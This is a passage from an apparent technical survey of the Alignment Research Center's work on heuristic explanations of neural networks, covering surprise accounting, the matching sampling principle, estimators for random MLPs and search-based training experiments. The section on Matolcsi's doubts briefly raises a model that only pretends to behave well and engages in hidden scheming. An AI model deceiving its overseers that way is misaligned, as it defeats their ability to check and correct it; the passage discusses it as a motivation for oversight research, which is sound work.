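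Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The commenter thought this made no difference and cited computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what many simple systems do is to run them. On this view, most true statements are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that follow a fixed updating rule) that takes 15,000 bits to describe might still be running after 15,000 steps, and perhaps it never stops, for no particular reason.

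ARC answered this with Hilton's selection rule. An automaton that keeps running is no coincidence if many automata do so. Even if only one in a million did, a vast number of the automata that can be described in 15,000 bits would keep running. The principle applies only to behaviour much rarer than the selection can account for.

A contributor to Edge illustrates the distinction with the claim that no power of two, written backwards, is a power of five. The contributor believes this is true but unprovable. The digits of a large power of two look random, and at most two powers of five have 20 digits, so the chance that a 20-digit power of two is a counterexample is below one in 10^18. For longer numbers the chance is even smaller. The claim may well be true for no reason, but it is what we would expect if the digits were random, so it doesn't call for an explanation.

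This reply doesn't answer the commenter's further argument that any formal system of heuristic arguments would presumably have blind spots, as systems of proof do, and that something in a blind spot would look like a coincidence without a reason. ARC concedes something close to this. It expects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

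The objection therefore counts against the claim that every mathematical truth has a short reason, but ARC doesn't make that claim. Its narrower claim remains open, with little evidence either way. ARC reports that small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with P have very obvious structure, but it is unknown whether large circuits do too. ARC has not worked on the conjecture directly for some time, although it describes its overall research agenda as resting partly on the conjecture and might change direction if it were refuted.

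### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes scoring an explanation of a network's behaviour by adding two quantities, both in bits, where a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things about the network have to hold for no apparent reason. The second is how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation.

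ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves are trees of seven gates each, both halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
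2. The final gate is an OR. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, exactly one of the two matching places has a NOT. At the seven later pairs of places, either both have one or neither does. These 15 matches cost 15 bits. If the AND and OR gates are still treated as random, the two halves now have a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
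4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven matches cost 7 bits. The bottom half is now the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit at first, but combining it with the pattern of AND and OR gates saves another 84 bits. A researcher who judged each observation separately could easily have discarded the pattern of NOT gates.

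A researcher doesn't need to test all 256 inputs first. Once 54 inputs have all given TRUE, the 23-bit explanation has a lower total than the others, and it correctly predicts the remaining 202. Hilton suggests applying the method to networks by finding the best explanation for something that sampling supports, such as a network misbehaving less than once in a million runs, and then using that explanation to estimate how rare the misbehaviour really is.

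Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data, but Hilton points out that the two methods have different purposes. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of it. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would instead select a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data well but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

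### When to stop looking

There might always be a better explanation that nobody has found, so ARC decides when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the surprise is much larger, Hilton's selection rule applies to the difference, and something remains to be explained. The best of a million random tables, described earlier, passes this test without any explanation.

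For the Boolean circuit, ARC knows how much optimisation there was, because the person who wrote the example also built the circuit. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact opposite, and joined the two with an OR. The whole circuit has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR, and 30 places that could each have a NOT or not, which makes 45 two-way choices. He made 21 of these at random for the top half, and the construction fixed the other 24, which amounts to 24 bits of optimisation. The explanation's total of 23 bits is within one bit of that, so the rule suggests stopping.

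A less demanding explanation still exists, because the bottom half only has to be TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. It doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the top half. For example, "x or y" combined by an OR with "not x or not y" is always TRUE, even though both halves use an OR gate. Three of the four ways to fill each matching pair of gates would have worked. If we notice only that a pair avoids the one bad combination, that pair contributes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, instead of 1 bit. For seven pairs this comes to 2.9 bits, which lowers the total from 23 to 18.9.

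This doesn't contradict ARC, which allows that the construction might have been accidentally redundant. The builder matched the two halves more closely than the behaviour required, so the behaviour needed fewer than 24 bits of optimisation. The stopping rule works best when the comparison includes only the selection that affected the behaviour in question.

The totals also depend on what else the circuit could have been, which ARC calls the reference class. Noticing the final OR counts as 1 bit only because the example allows two kinds of gate. If the gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, it would count as 4 bits. Hilton acknowledges that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that ARC has not resolved the problem. The total surprise and the optimisation can be compared only when both counts use the same reference class. That is easy to arrange for a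 hand-built circuit, but there is no agreed list of what a trained network might have been.

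## What an explanation should say about a lucky parameter setting

ARC's more recent approach judges an explanation by its usefulness instead of counting bits of surprise. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the network's average behaviour, and the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. This standard also determines fairly precisely how an explanation should treat luck in the parameters.

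### The matching sampling principle

Understanding a network can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. In an example from ARC, a detector raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities to get an alarm rate of about one in 10^18 inputs. Estimating that rate by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

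ARC turned this idea into the matching sampling principle in 2025. The first version has a flaw but is easier to follow. It holds that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and every parameter setting θ has an explanation π, at most a constant number of times longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G_M(θ, π, ε) takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
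- Its squared error is within the limit that sampling would meet: (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)].
- G_M is mechanistic.

Here x is a random input, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over inputs. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of exactly ε² · Var_x. If ε is 0.01 and the network outputs yes on about half of inputs, G_M is allowed the time of 10,000 runs and an error of half a percentage point.

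ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" beyond the working rule described earlier, but it illustrates that rule with an example. Suppose π suggests that a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else of use. G_M runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but G_M has to return 100/2^n, counting every untested input as the 0 that π suggests. If the network outputs 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and G_M may return 1 only after reading it.

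The flaw in this version is that π could simply contain the right answer for G_M to copy. To prevent this, ARC requires π to help with many questions at once. The network now takes a context c as well as x, and G_M must estimate the average over x for a random c that was unknown when π was written. The accuracy condition becomes:

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

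If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible questions, and π can hold the answers to only a tiny fraction of them. If c had only ten bits, π could hold all 1,024 answers, because a list of that length is much shorter than the parameters of a typical network.

The condition requires accuracy only on average over c, because some architectures can run c as a program, and a π written in advance can't explain the worst program someone might supply.

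### Why ordinary luck can be left out

For the ten-bit circuit discussed earlier, π specifies only that ten bits matter, and G_M has to estimate the share of yeses. Running 512 of the 1,024 cases and counting the rest as evenly split gives a quarter of the expected squared error of 512 random draws. Because this improvement is modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

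The same reasoning applies to any random yes/no table with m entries. Over many such tables, the share of yeses has a variance of 1/(4m) around one half, while sampling with k runs has an expected squared error of about 1/(4k). If k is smaller than m, guessing one half is on average more accurate than sampling. If k is m or more, G_M can run every entry and get the exact share. So π can leave out accidental luck without making the estimator on average less accurate than sampling.

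### Finding the explanation during training

The principle as stated guarantees only that a good explanation exists. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain", which also requires an algorithm to find one. For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed s into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant number of times longer than T. The accuracy condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

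E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as T builds structure into the parameters. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case where T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can find the worst θ and E can find the most helpful π.

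ARC has another reason to follow the training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless, but a record of how they were produced could still show what the network does.

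### When training selects for luck

The hard case is a training algorithm that tries many random θ and keeps one whose average output is far from what you would expect from its structure. E has access to the whole search, so it can state in π that this θ is unlucky, but it can't give a short proof, because the discarded θ may have exactly the same structure. ARC concludes that E can only assert the bad luck, and G_M has to accept this without proof.

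The best of a million 1,024-entry tables, which has about 57.6% yeses, shows how useful that assertion can be. Suppose G_M has time for 100 runs:

- Sampling would typically be off by about 5 percentage points.
- If π doesn't mention the search, G_M treats the 924 unseen entries as evenly split, and its estimate is about 7 points too low.
- If π states that the table had the most yeses out of a million, G_M can start from 57.6% and will typically be off by less than half a point.

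Without the information about the search, G_M would do worse than sampling for any budget between about 50 and 800 runs.

ARC first says that π should describe only the structure of θ and not its randomness, then refines this rule because of the unlucky case: π should leave out accidental randomness but report "weird randomness due to some fact about the training process". The arithmetic supports this distinction, because accidental luck differs from seed to seed and stays within the error limit on average, whereas a search for yeses raises the share on every seed.

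### The cost of checking the claim

ARC gives two reasons for accepting explanations that G_M can't verify. First, "train and explain" already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds, whether or not G_M can check π. Second, if π may include the fact that a brute-force search selected θ, it seems equally fair to include the fact that an all-knowing adversary selected θ, when one did.

The example for the second reason is a random oracle, in which every θ gives a completely different random function. The adversary chooses the θ whose average output is furthest from one half. If π can describe the function as a random oracle but can't assert that it is an unlucky one, G_M needs the extra running time mentioned earlier. The factor is |θ|, the number of bits in the parameters, and it follows from how extreme the worst of many random draws can be:

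1. With |θ| bits, the adversary can choose among 2^|θ| random functions.
2. Suppose each function answers yes or no on m inputs, where m is much larger than |θ|. The usual squared deviation of its share of yeses from one half is 1/(4m).
3. For this many draws, the earlier bound of √(2 ln N) standard deviations is nearly exact. With N = 2^|θ|, its square is 2|θ| ln 2, or about 1.39|θ|. The worst function therefore has a squared deviation about 1.39|θ| times the usual one.
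4. Sampling with k runs has a squared error of about 1/(4k), so it becomes more accurate than guessing one half once k exceeds m/(1.39|θ|).
5. Beyond that point, G_M has to run a substantial fraction of all m inputs to keep up, because each run tells it about only one input. A budget of |θ| × k runs is enough, up to a constant factor, and it covers every input once k reaches m/|θ|.

For example, suppose θ has 1,000 bits and there are 2^20 inputs, or about a million. A typical function is within about 0.05 percentage points of one half, but the worst is about 1.8 points away. Sampling 3,000 inputs would typically give an error of 0.9 points. To reduce the error to about 0.05 points without information about the bad luck, G_M would have to run about half of the million inputs.

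This extra deviation applies to a single fixed question. If the random function also depends on the context, and the contexts far outnumber the bits in θ, the adversary can't find a θ that is very unlucky in most of them. For example, with 2^40 contexts and 16 billion bits of parameters, the worst choice would raise the average squared deviation by only about 20%. Selected luck is therefore mainly a problem when the question is about the behaviour that the search selected for.

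### Missing records and unusual seeds

E can report selected luck only if it has access to the search. Many published networks have no public record of their discarded runs, so someone who explains one later can describe its structure but can't tell whether an unexplained lean towards yes is accidental or selected. If there are only 1,024 cases, they can count the yeses and report the result as a measurement. If there are too many cases to count, they can estimate the share by sampling, but that estimate isn't a mechanistic explanation.

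In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) also expect estimators for trained or adversarially chosen networks to need access to the training or selection process. For selection among complete runs, a useful record could be quite short, stating only how many candidates there were, what score was used to choose between them, and whether anyone later chose among the winners.

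Even with a complete record, "train and explain" guarantees accuracy only on average over seeds. If the variance of the outputs is similar for every seed, at most one seed in 100 can have a squared error more than 100 times the permitted average, but we can't tell from the guarantee which seeds those are.

This is a bigger problem if someone chooses the network because it is unusual. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks and asks for an explanation of the oddest one. If the estimator's errors are normally distributed, the largest squared error among the 1,000 will be about 12 times the average, and the oddest network may well be the one with that error. Including the team's choice in T solves this, because training then means producing 1,000 networks and keeping the oddest. The corresponding E has access to all 1,000 and can report how the team made its choice. The original principle covers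 every θ, so it doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find π.

### Doubts about finding explanations during training

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. ARC has since highlighted his criticisms on its blog. His biggest concern is about facts that a network learns from data. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation has to take this pattern as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that a model behaves well whenever it is prompted to could miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi doesn't see how to decide which patterns an explanation should take as given.

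He also worries about how E would use its limited computing time. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. If E is rewarded for finding deeper explanations, it might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's behaviour. E also has to start during the earliest stage of training, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter. If a company builds on a model that it trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

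Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, and he recalled that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%.

An early reply was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. No one specifies which facts a model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, so a suitable measure of explanation quality might let E make the same choices. Matolcsi thought a preference for simplicity could explain why training produces capable models, but he didn't see what would make E explain hidden scheming while ignoring other details that have no effect on performance.

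In 2026, ARC adopted the bolder goal of explaining everything about a purely computational system, including why losing a queen makes a chess-playing network less likely to win. It would take only facts about outside data as given, and these should be as simple as possible. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple enough to assume, but "this model always behaves well" is not, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

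ARC also no longer thinks that E has to select which behaviours to work on. Instead, a single π about as long as θ should describe the whole model's structure, and G_M can use its running time to work out the unstructured details. A very specific question may still need extra advice, roughly one bit for each bit needed to specify the question. This is consistent with the selection arithmetic, because choosing a question after looking at the network is also selection.

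This reply gives a clear boundary for networks that work in a fully defined setting such as chess. It is less convincing for models trained on real-world data, and an ARC researcher had already conceded that every realistic application to alignment would face the problem of facts learned from data. The reply also doesn't show that E can keep up with training.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than producing the behaviour. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

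### An estimator for random networks

So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights. These networks don't need an explanation π because they have no structure to describe, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out. Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method estimates a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

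The method uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the weights to calculate how each layer's multiplications and additions change the cumulants.
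3. Approximate the effect of the activation function with a series of polynomials, and mostly keep only cumulants up to a chosen order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, then return the first-order cumulants of the output as the estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments use ReLU, with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and five seeds for each configuration. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reference values.

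At width 256, the best versions outperform sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K in wide networks, but in narrow ones a higher K can make the estimate worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the methods are often slower than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of hardware optimisation.

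The advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. In one test on a network with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For events with a probability of about two in a million, the relative error was under 30%. Sampling with that much computation would almost always miss such events and is less accurate than guessing zero.

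### Why trained networks are harder

The estimator relies on the distributions inside a random network being close to normal, so that low-order cumulants contain most of the important information. The Alignment Research Center notes that training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important. For example, suppose three units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so an estimator that uses only averages and covariances would not detect the connection. If it treated all three as independent, it would estimate that they are all +1 on one input in eight, when the true share is one in four. Advice that the third unit is the product of the other two would correct the estimate.

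ARC hopes that the advice π can specify which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track, and that E can update π after each gradient step. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained. Here π consists of coefficients that describe the network's function. ARC believes E can learn these coefficients during training, but it was still working on an efficient way to turn them into an estimate. ARC has since acknowledged that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimator.

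One proposal is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The explanation would describe that distribution, and the estimator would treat the remaining details of the weights as random. Explaining a particular trained network would then be a problem about typical random networks again, but with more complicated randomness.

Such a distribution would also compress the weights. In ARC's version of this idea, π is a much shorter program that can quickly reconstruct θ. The hope is that any structure that would mislead the estimator would also make θ compressible. After compression, an estimator that works for incompressible parameters should be enough.

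The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this works exactly as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function to its weights, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The useful structure might then be in the function's output, where compressing the weights would not reveal it.

The time needed to reconstruct the weights also matters. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program and a seed could in principle reproduce it, but only by repeating the training. ARC suggests that the explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

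The slower programs could be useful when θ was selected for being lucky. If a search through random oracles picks the most extreme one, θ has a short description, "the θ whose average is furthest from one half", but recovering θ from that description means repeating the search. A fast compression of the weights would therefore not capture how θ was selected. A series of programs could include the search itself, which would give G_M this information even though G_M could not run the search within its time limit to check it.

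## Experiments that choose networks by search alone

Some researchers have trained networks by selection alone, without gradients. They draw parameters at random and keep a draw that scores well. On inputs that the search never scored, networks chosen this way do much better than the random tables discussed earlier. A table chosen for its correct answers on 32 inputs still has random answers for every other input.

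### Guess-and-check training

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, trained image classifiers by guess and check. A program set every weight to a random value between −1 and 1 and tested whether the network labelled all the training images correctly. If it didn't, the program drew a completely new set of weights, repeating this until a network passed.

Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters. It had to tell apart two classes of images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or small photographs from CIFAR-10. They used 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. As a control, they trained the same design by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The two methods had very similar test accuracy when the networks had similar training losses. On the digits, guess and check did much better than linear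 models, which only add up weighted pixel values.

The search stops at the first network that fits, so the number of networks tried varies from run to run. The training sets had to be tiny to keep the search feasible. If each network labelled the images by coin flip, fitting 32 images would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, and each further image would double that.

By the same calculation, fitting 32 images takes 32 bits of selection. If the chosen network then labels 60% of the 10,000 test images correctly, that would be a coincidence of at least 290 bits in a random table with evenly split entries. The search could not have selected for this because it never scored those images. LeNet's answers on different images must therefore be related, unlike coin flips, so a setting that gets the training images right tends to get others right too.

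Nothing in the design forces networks found by random search to generalize. Chiang and colleagues point out that the same network has parameter settings that label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, but random guesses seldom land on them. The proposed explanation is the volume hypothesis, which says that settings that generalize well take up much more of the parameter space than settings that fit the training data by accident. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contrasts this hypothesis with the conventional view that gradient descent is responsible for generalization.

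### Why simple functions take up more room

A single unit shows how unequal the volumes can be. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. The three parameters are uniform between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible yes/no functions of two inputs, and integrating over the parameters gives each function's share of the parameter space. "Always yes" occupies 13/48, or 27%, and "yes unless both inputs are 1" occupies 1/48, or 2%. "Yes when the inputs differ" occupies none, because a single unit can't compute it.

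If we train this unit by guess and check on every input except the one where both values are 1, with all three labelled yes, only the first two functions fit. Of the guesses that fit, 13 in 14 give yes on the missing case, whereas a random table would do so half the time. But if the true rule is "yes unless both inputs are 1", those 13 are wrong, so a preference for simple functions only helps when the data follow a simple rule.

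The same reasoning applies to networks of any size:

1. Suppose one random setting in 2^b computes the correct function. These settings fit every training set.
2. A setting that is wrong on more than a fraction e of new inputs fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is less than exp(−en).
3. On average, the inaccurate settings that still fit therefore make up less than exp(−en) of the parameter space.
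4. Once exp(−en) is much smaller than 2^−b, nearly all the settings that fit are accurate.

If b is 100 and e is 1%, about 7,400 examples are enough to leave less than a 1% chance that a random fitting network is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. The number of weights affects this calculation only through b. Finding a fitting network by guessing could take up to about 2^100 attempts, so the argument describes the result of a blind search that would take too long to run in practice.

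Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, work out how much freedom the weights of a ReLU network have when it computes the correct function. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and that the network being trained is larger, with width W and depth D, so it can contain the small one. In each layer, the w units that reproduce the small network each have about W incoming weights, which must stay close to suitable values. The remaining weights can be almost anything. The large network has roughly W²D weights, but only about wWD of them are constrained. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about one weight in a hundred is constrained.

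The theorem applies to a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that fit n examples, with every weight in a fixed range. With high probability, its error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where w and d are the width and depth of the smallest network that explains the data. The extra factor of d allows for small changes in the weights whose effects grow from layer to layer. The bound depends on the size of this smallest network even though the draw isn't weighted toward small networks. It is informative only with enough data: if w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, it needs well over 300,000 examples.

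Madhow and Wang also cover training sets with m altered labels, which the network must fit too. The bound then becomes W(wD + m)d/n. With enough correct examples, a randomly chosen network that fits the training set therefore follows the true rule almost everywhere while also reproducing the false labels. An explanation of such a network would need both the rule and a list of exceptions.

A network found by blind search can still contain structure that makes its behaviour on new inputs predictable, however many chances the search had to succeed by luck.

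### How far gradient descent departs from random draws

If gradient descent simply found a typical member of the set of fitting networks, these results would carry over to ordinary training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests this by comparing two probabilities for the same function f and training set S:

- P_B(f|S) is the probability that a random setting computes f, given that it makes no errors on S. Guess and check would produce f with this probability. For a function that fits S, it equals the share of the parameter space that computes f divided by the share that fits S. In the single-unit example, it is 13/14 for "always yes".
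- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a network trained by SGD, or one of its variants, to zero error on S ends up computing f.

The two probabilities correlated well for several standard architectures and datasets. A tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability under random sampling, and SGD mostly found those same functions. The study concludes that, when the architecture has a strong bias of this kind, SGD behaves "to first order" like random sampling and isn't the main source of the preference for simple functions. It also reports second-order differences between SGD and random sampling.

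Those differences could matter a great deal to someone explaining an unusual network. Repeated training can only measure P_SGD for functions that appear in some of the runs, so the comparison is most reliable for common outcomes. Two procedures can agree closely on the functions that account for most runs and still differ by a large factor on a function that appears once in a million runs.

The guess-and-check experiments have a similar limitation. Two networks can both label every training image correctly and still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how strongly each network favours the right class. Multiplying the weights by a constant can lower the loss without changing any answer, so Chiang and colleagues first rescaled each layer to a standard size. They compared guess and check with SGD only among networks with similar losses. Without this matching, SGD did much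 better, because most successful guesses had high losses and networks with higher losses were less accurate on new images. The experiment therefore supports the claim that random and trained networks generalize similarly at the same loss, but SGD reaches low losses that random guesses rarely reach.

Another objection is that thirty-two images are very few, and nobody can run guess and check on the datasets that people use in practice. For more images and classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods without gradients. Pattern search changes one parameter at a time, and random greedy search tries random settings near the best one so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, since both methods build on earlier successes instead of drawing fresh networks. The counting argument above isn't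 limited to small datasets, but it assumes that networks are drawn uniformly, which gradient descent doesn't do.

A large volume also doesn't show that a function is desirable. Chiang and colleagues compare two class boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other, and suggest that image classifiers may be easy to fool because fragile boundaries occupy more volume. If so, the weakness would reappear after retraining and would have a cause in the architecture, even though no training example rewarded it.

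### Subnetworks of random weights

Another way to search without adjusting weights is to leave them at their random starting values and choose which connections to keep. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) did this with a Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier. The random network contained a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and just as accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. As the random networks became wider and deeper, their best subnetworks approached the accuracy of networks with learned weights.

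The edge-popup method gives each connection a score and uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed, so the search is guided, although people sometimes describe it as finding a good network by luck. A network with n connections has 2^n subnetworks, so choosing one can supply up to n bits of selection, or tens of millions of bits for a Wide ResNet-50.

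This much selection would be enough to memorize many labels, so the number of candidates can't rule out luck here. Accuracy on photographs outside the training set is better evidence, because memorized labels wouldn't help with those. The structure lies in the pattern of remaining connections. Someone who looked only at the individual weights would find the random numbers set at initialization and could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to explain.

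### Perturbed copies of pretrained models

Large language models are much too big to find by guess and check from scratch, but random search can start from a trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and added a little random noise to every weight in each copy. They scored the copies on 200 examples of a task, kept the best 50, and used a vote among those 50 to answer each test question. Keeping the top 1% amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection for each copy kept.

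The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the seven tasks ranged from mathematics to chemistry. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on unseen Countdown problems rose from 64.8% to 85.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and from 10.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 8.4%. When Gan and Isola applied the method to networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

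They attribute the gains to the region around the pretrained weights, which they describe as a thicket of specialists in different tasks. In a test of 500 perturbed copies per model, the share that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, grew from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, it grew from 8% to 60%. If 60% of random changes do no harm, finding a harmless one takes less than one bit of selection, so almost all the ability must come from pretraining.

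A much smaller experiment shows how pretraining could have this effect. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 perturbed copies on a straight line. Without pretraining, no copy continued the line well. After pretraining on several types of curve, the copies continued it in different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it brought no improvement.

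Some of the improvement on real tasks was superficial. For a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0% of test answers became correct only because the voting copies put them in the required format. For another 12.3%, the voting copies corrected a wrong answer from the original model.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one version, they left the weights unchanged and added fixed random noise to each copy's final scores for possible next words or word fragments, so that each copy favoured some words over others. In another, they removed selection and took a vote among 50 ordinary random answers from the original model. The table shows accuracy on test questions, in per cent, using the original code with 5,000 candidates for the two methods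 that involve selection.

| Model and task | Original model | Noise in all weights, best 50 vote | Noise in output scores, best 50 vote | 50 ordinary answers vote, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

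Across 28 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22. The output version was better in three and worse in three. The gains therefore don't require specialists among the nearby weights. For the stronger models, voting alone produces most of the gain, because different attempts make different mistakes and the right answer is often the most common one. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for voting without selection with OLMo on Countdown problems, 25 points below the later figure, and their argument relied partly on that control scoring low.

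Selection did improve the scores of weaker models, but not always by finding networks that could do the task. On a chemistry task with ten types of reaction, always naming the most common type gives 31.9% accuracy. With the original code, both selection methods scored exactly that on all three Qwen models. The search had found this rule, which is simple and works on new examples but involves no chemistry.

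The most useful result for anyone explaining a single network is that the best individual copy lost most of its advantage on new examples. On Countdown, the best perturbed copy of OLMo-3-7B beat the original by 11 points on the examples used for selection but by only 2.4 on new ones. Dufour and colleagues also compared the top copies with random ones on 200 new problems. The original scored 67.7%, random copies averaged 69.4%, and the top copies averaged 69.7%, so selection added 0.3 points.

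Luck in the evaluation can account for most of the 11-point lead. When Dufour and colleagues added noise to single components of a model, the noisy copies' scores on the 200 selection examples often had a standard deviation of two or three points. With that much spread, the best of a few thousand equally good copies should score roughly 7 to 10 points above their average. If a researcher examined the winning copy to find out why it was so good at Countdown, the explanation would mostly be that it happened to suit the 200 examples chosen.

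The 50 best sets of noise were no more alike in direction than random sets, so their directions give no sign of a shared cause either. Averaging the weights of the best copies gave a model that scored 68.4% on Countdown, less than two points above the original, while a vote among 50 copies scored over 90%.

Dufour and colleagues claim only that these gains don't depend on useful structure around the pretrained weights, not that such structure is absent. Their language experiments use models with at most 7 billion parameters. Gan and Isola found the highest share of helpful changes at 32 billion, and nobody has yet reported the same comparison at that size.

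## What changes when the same network is trained again

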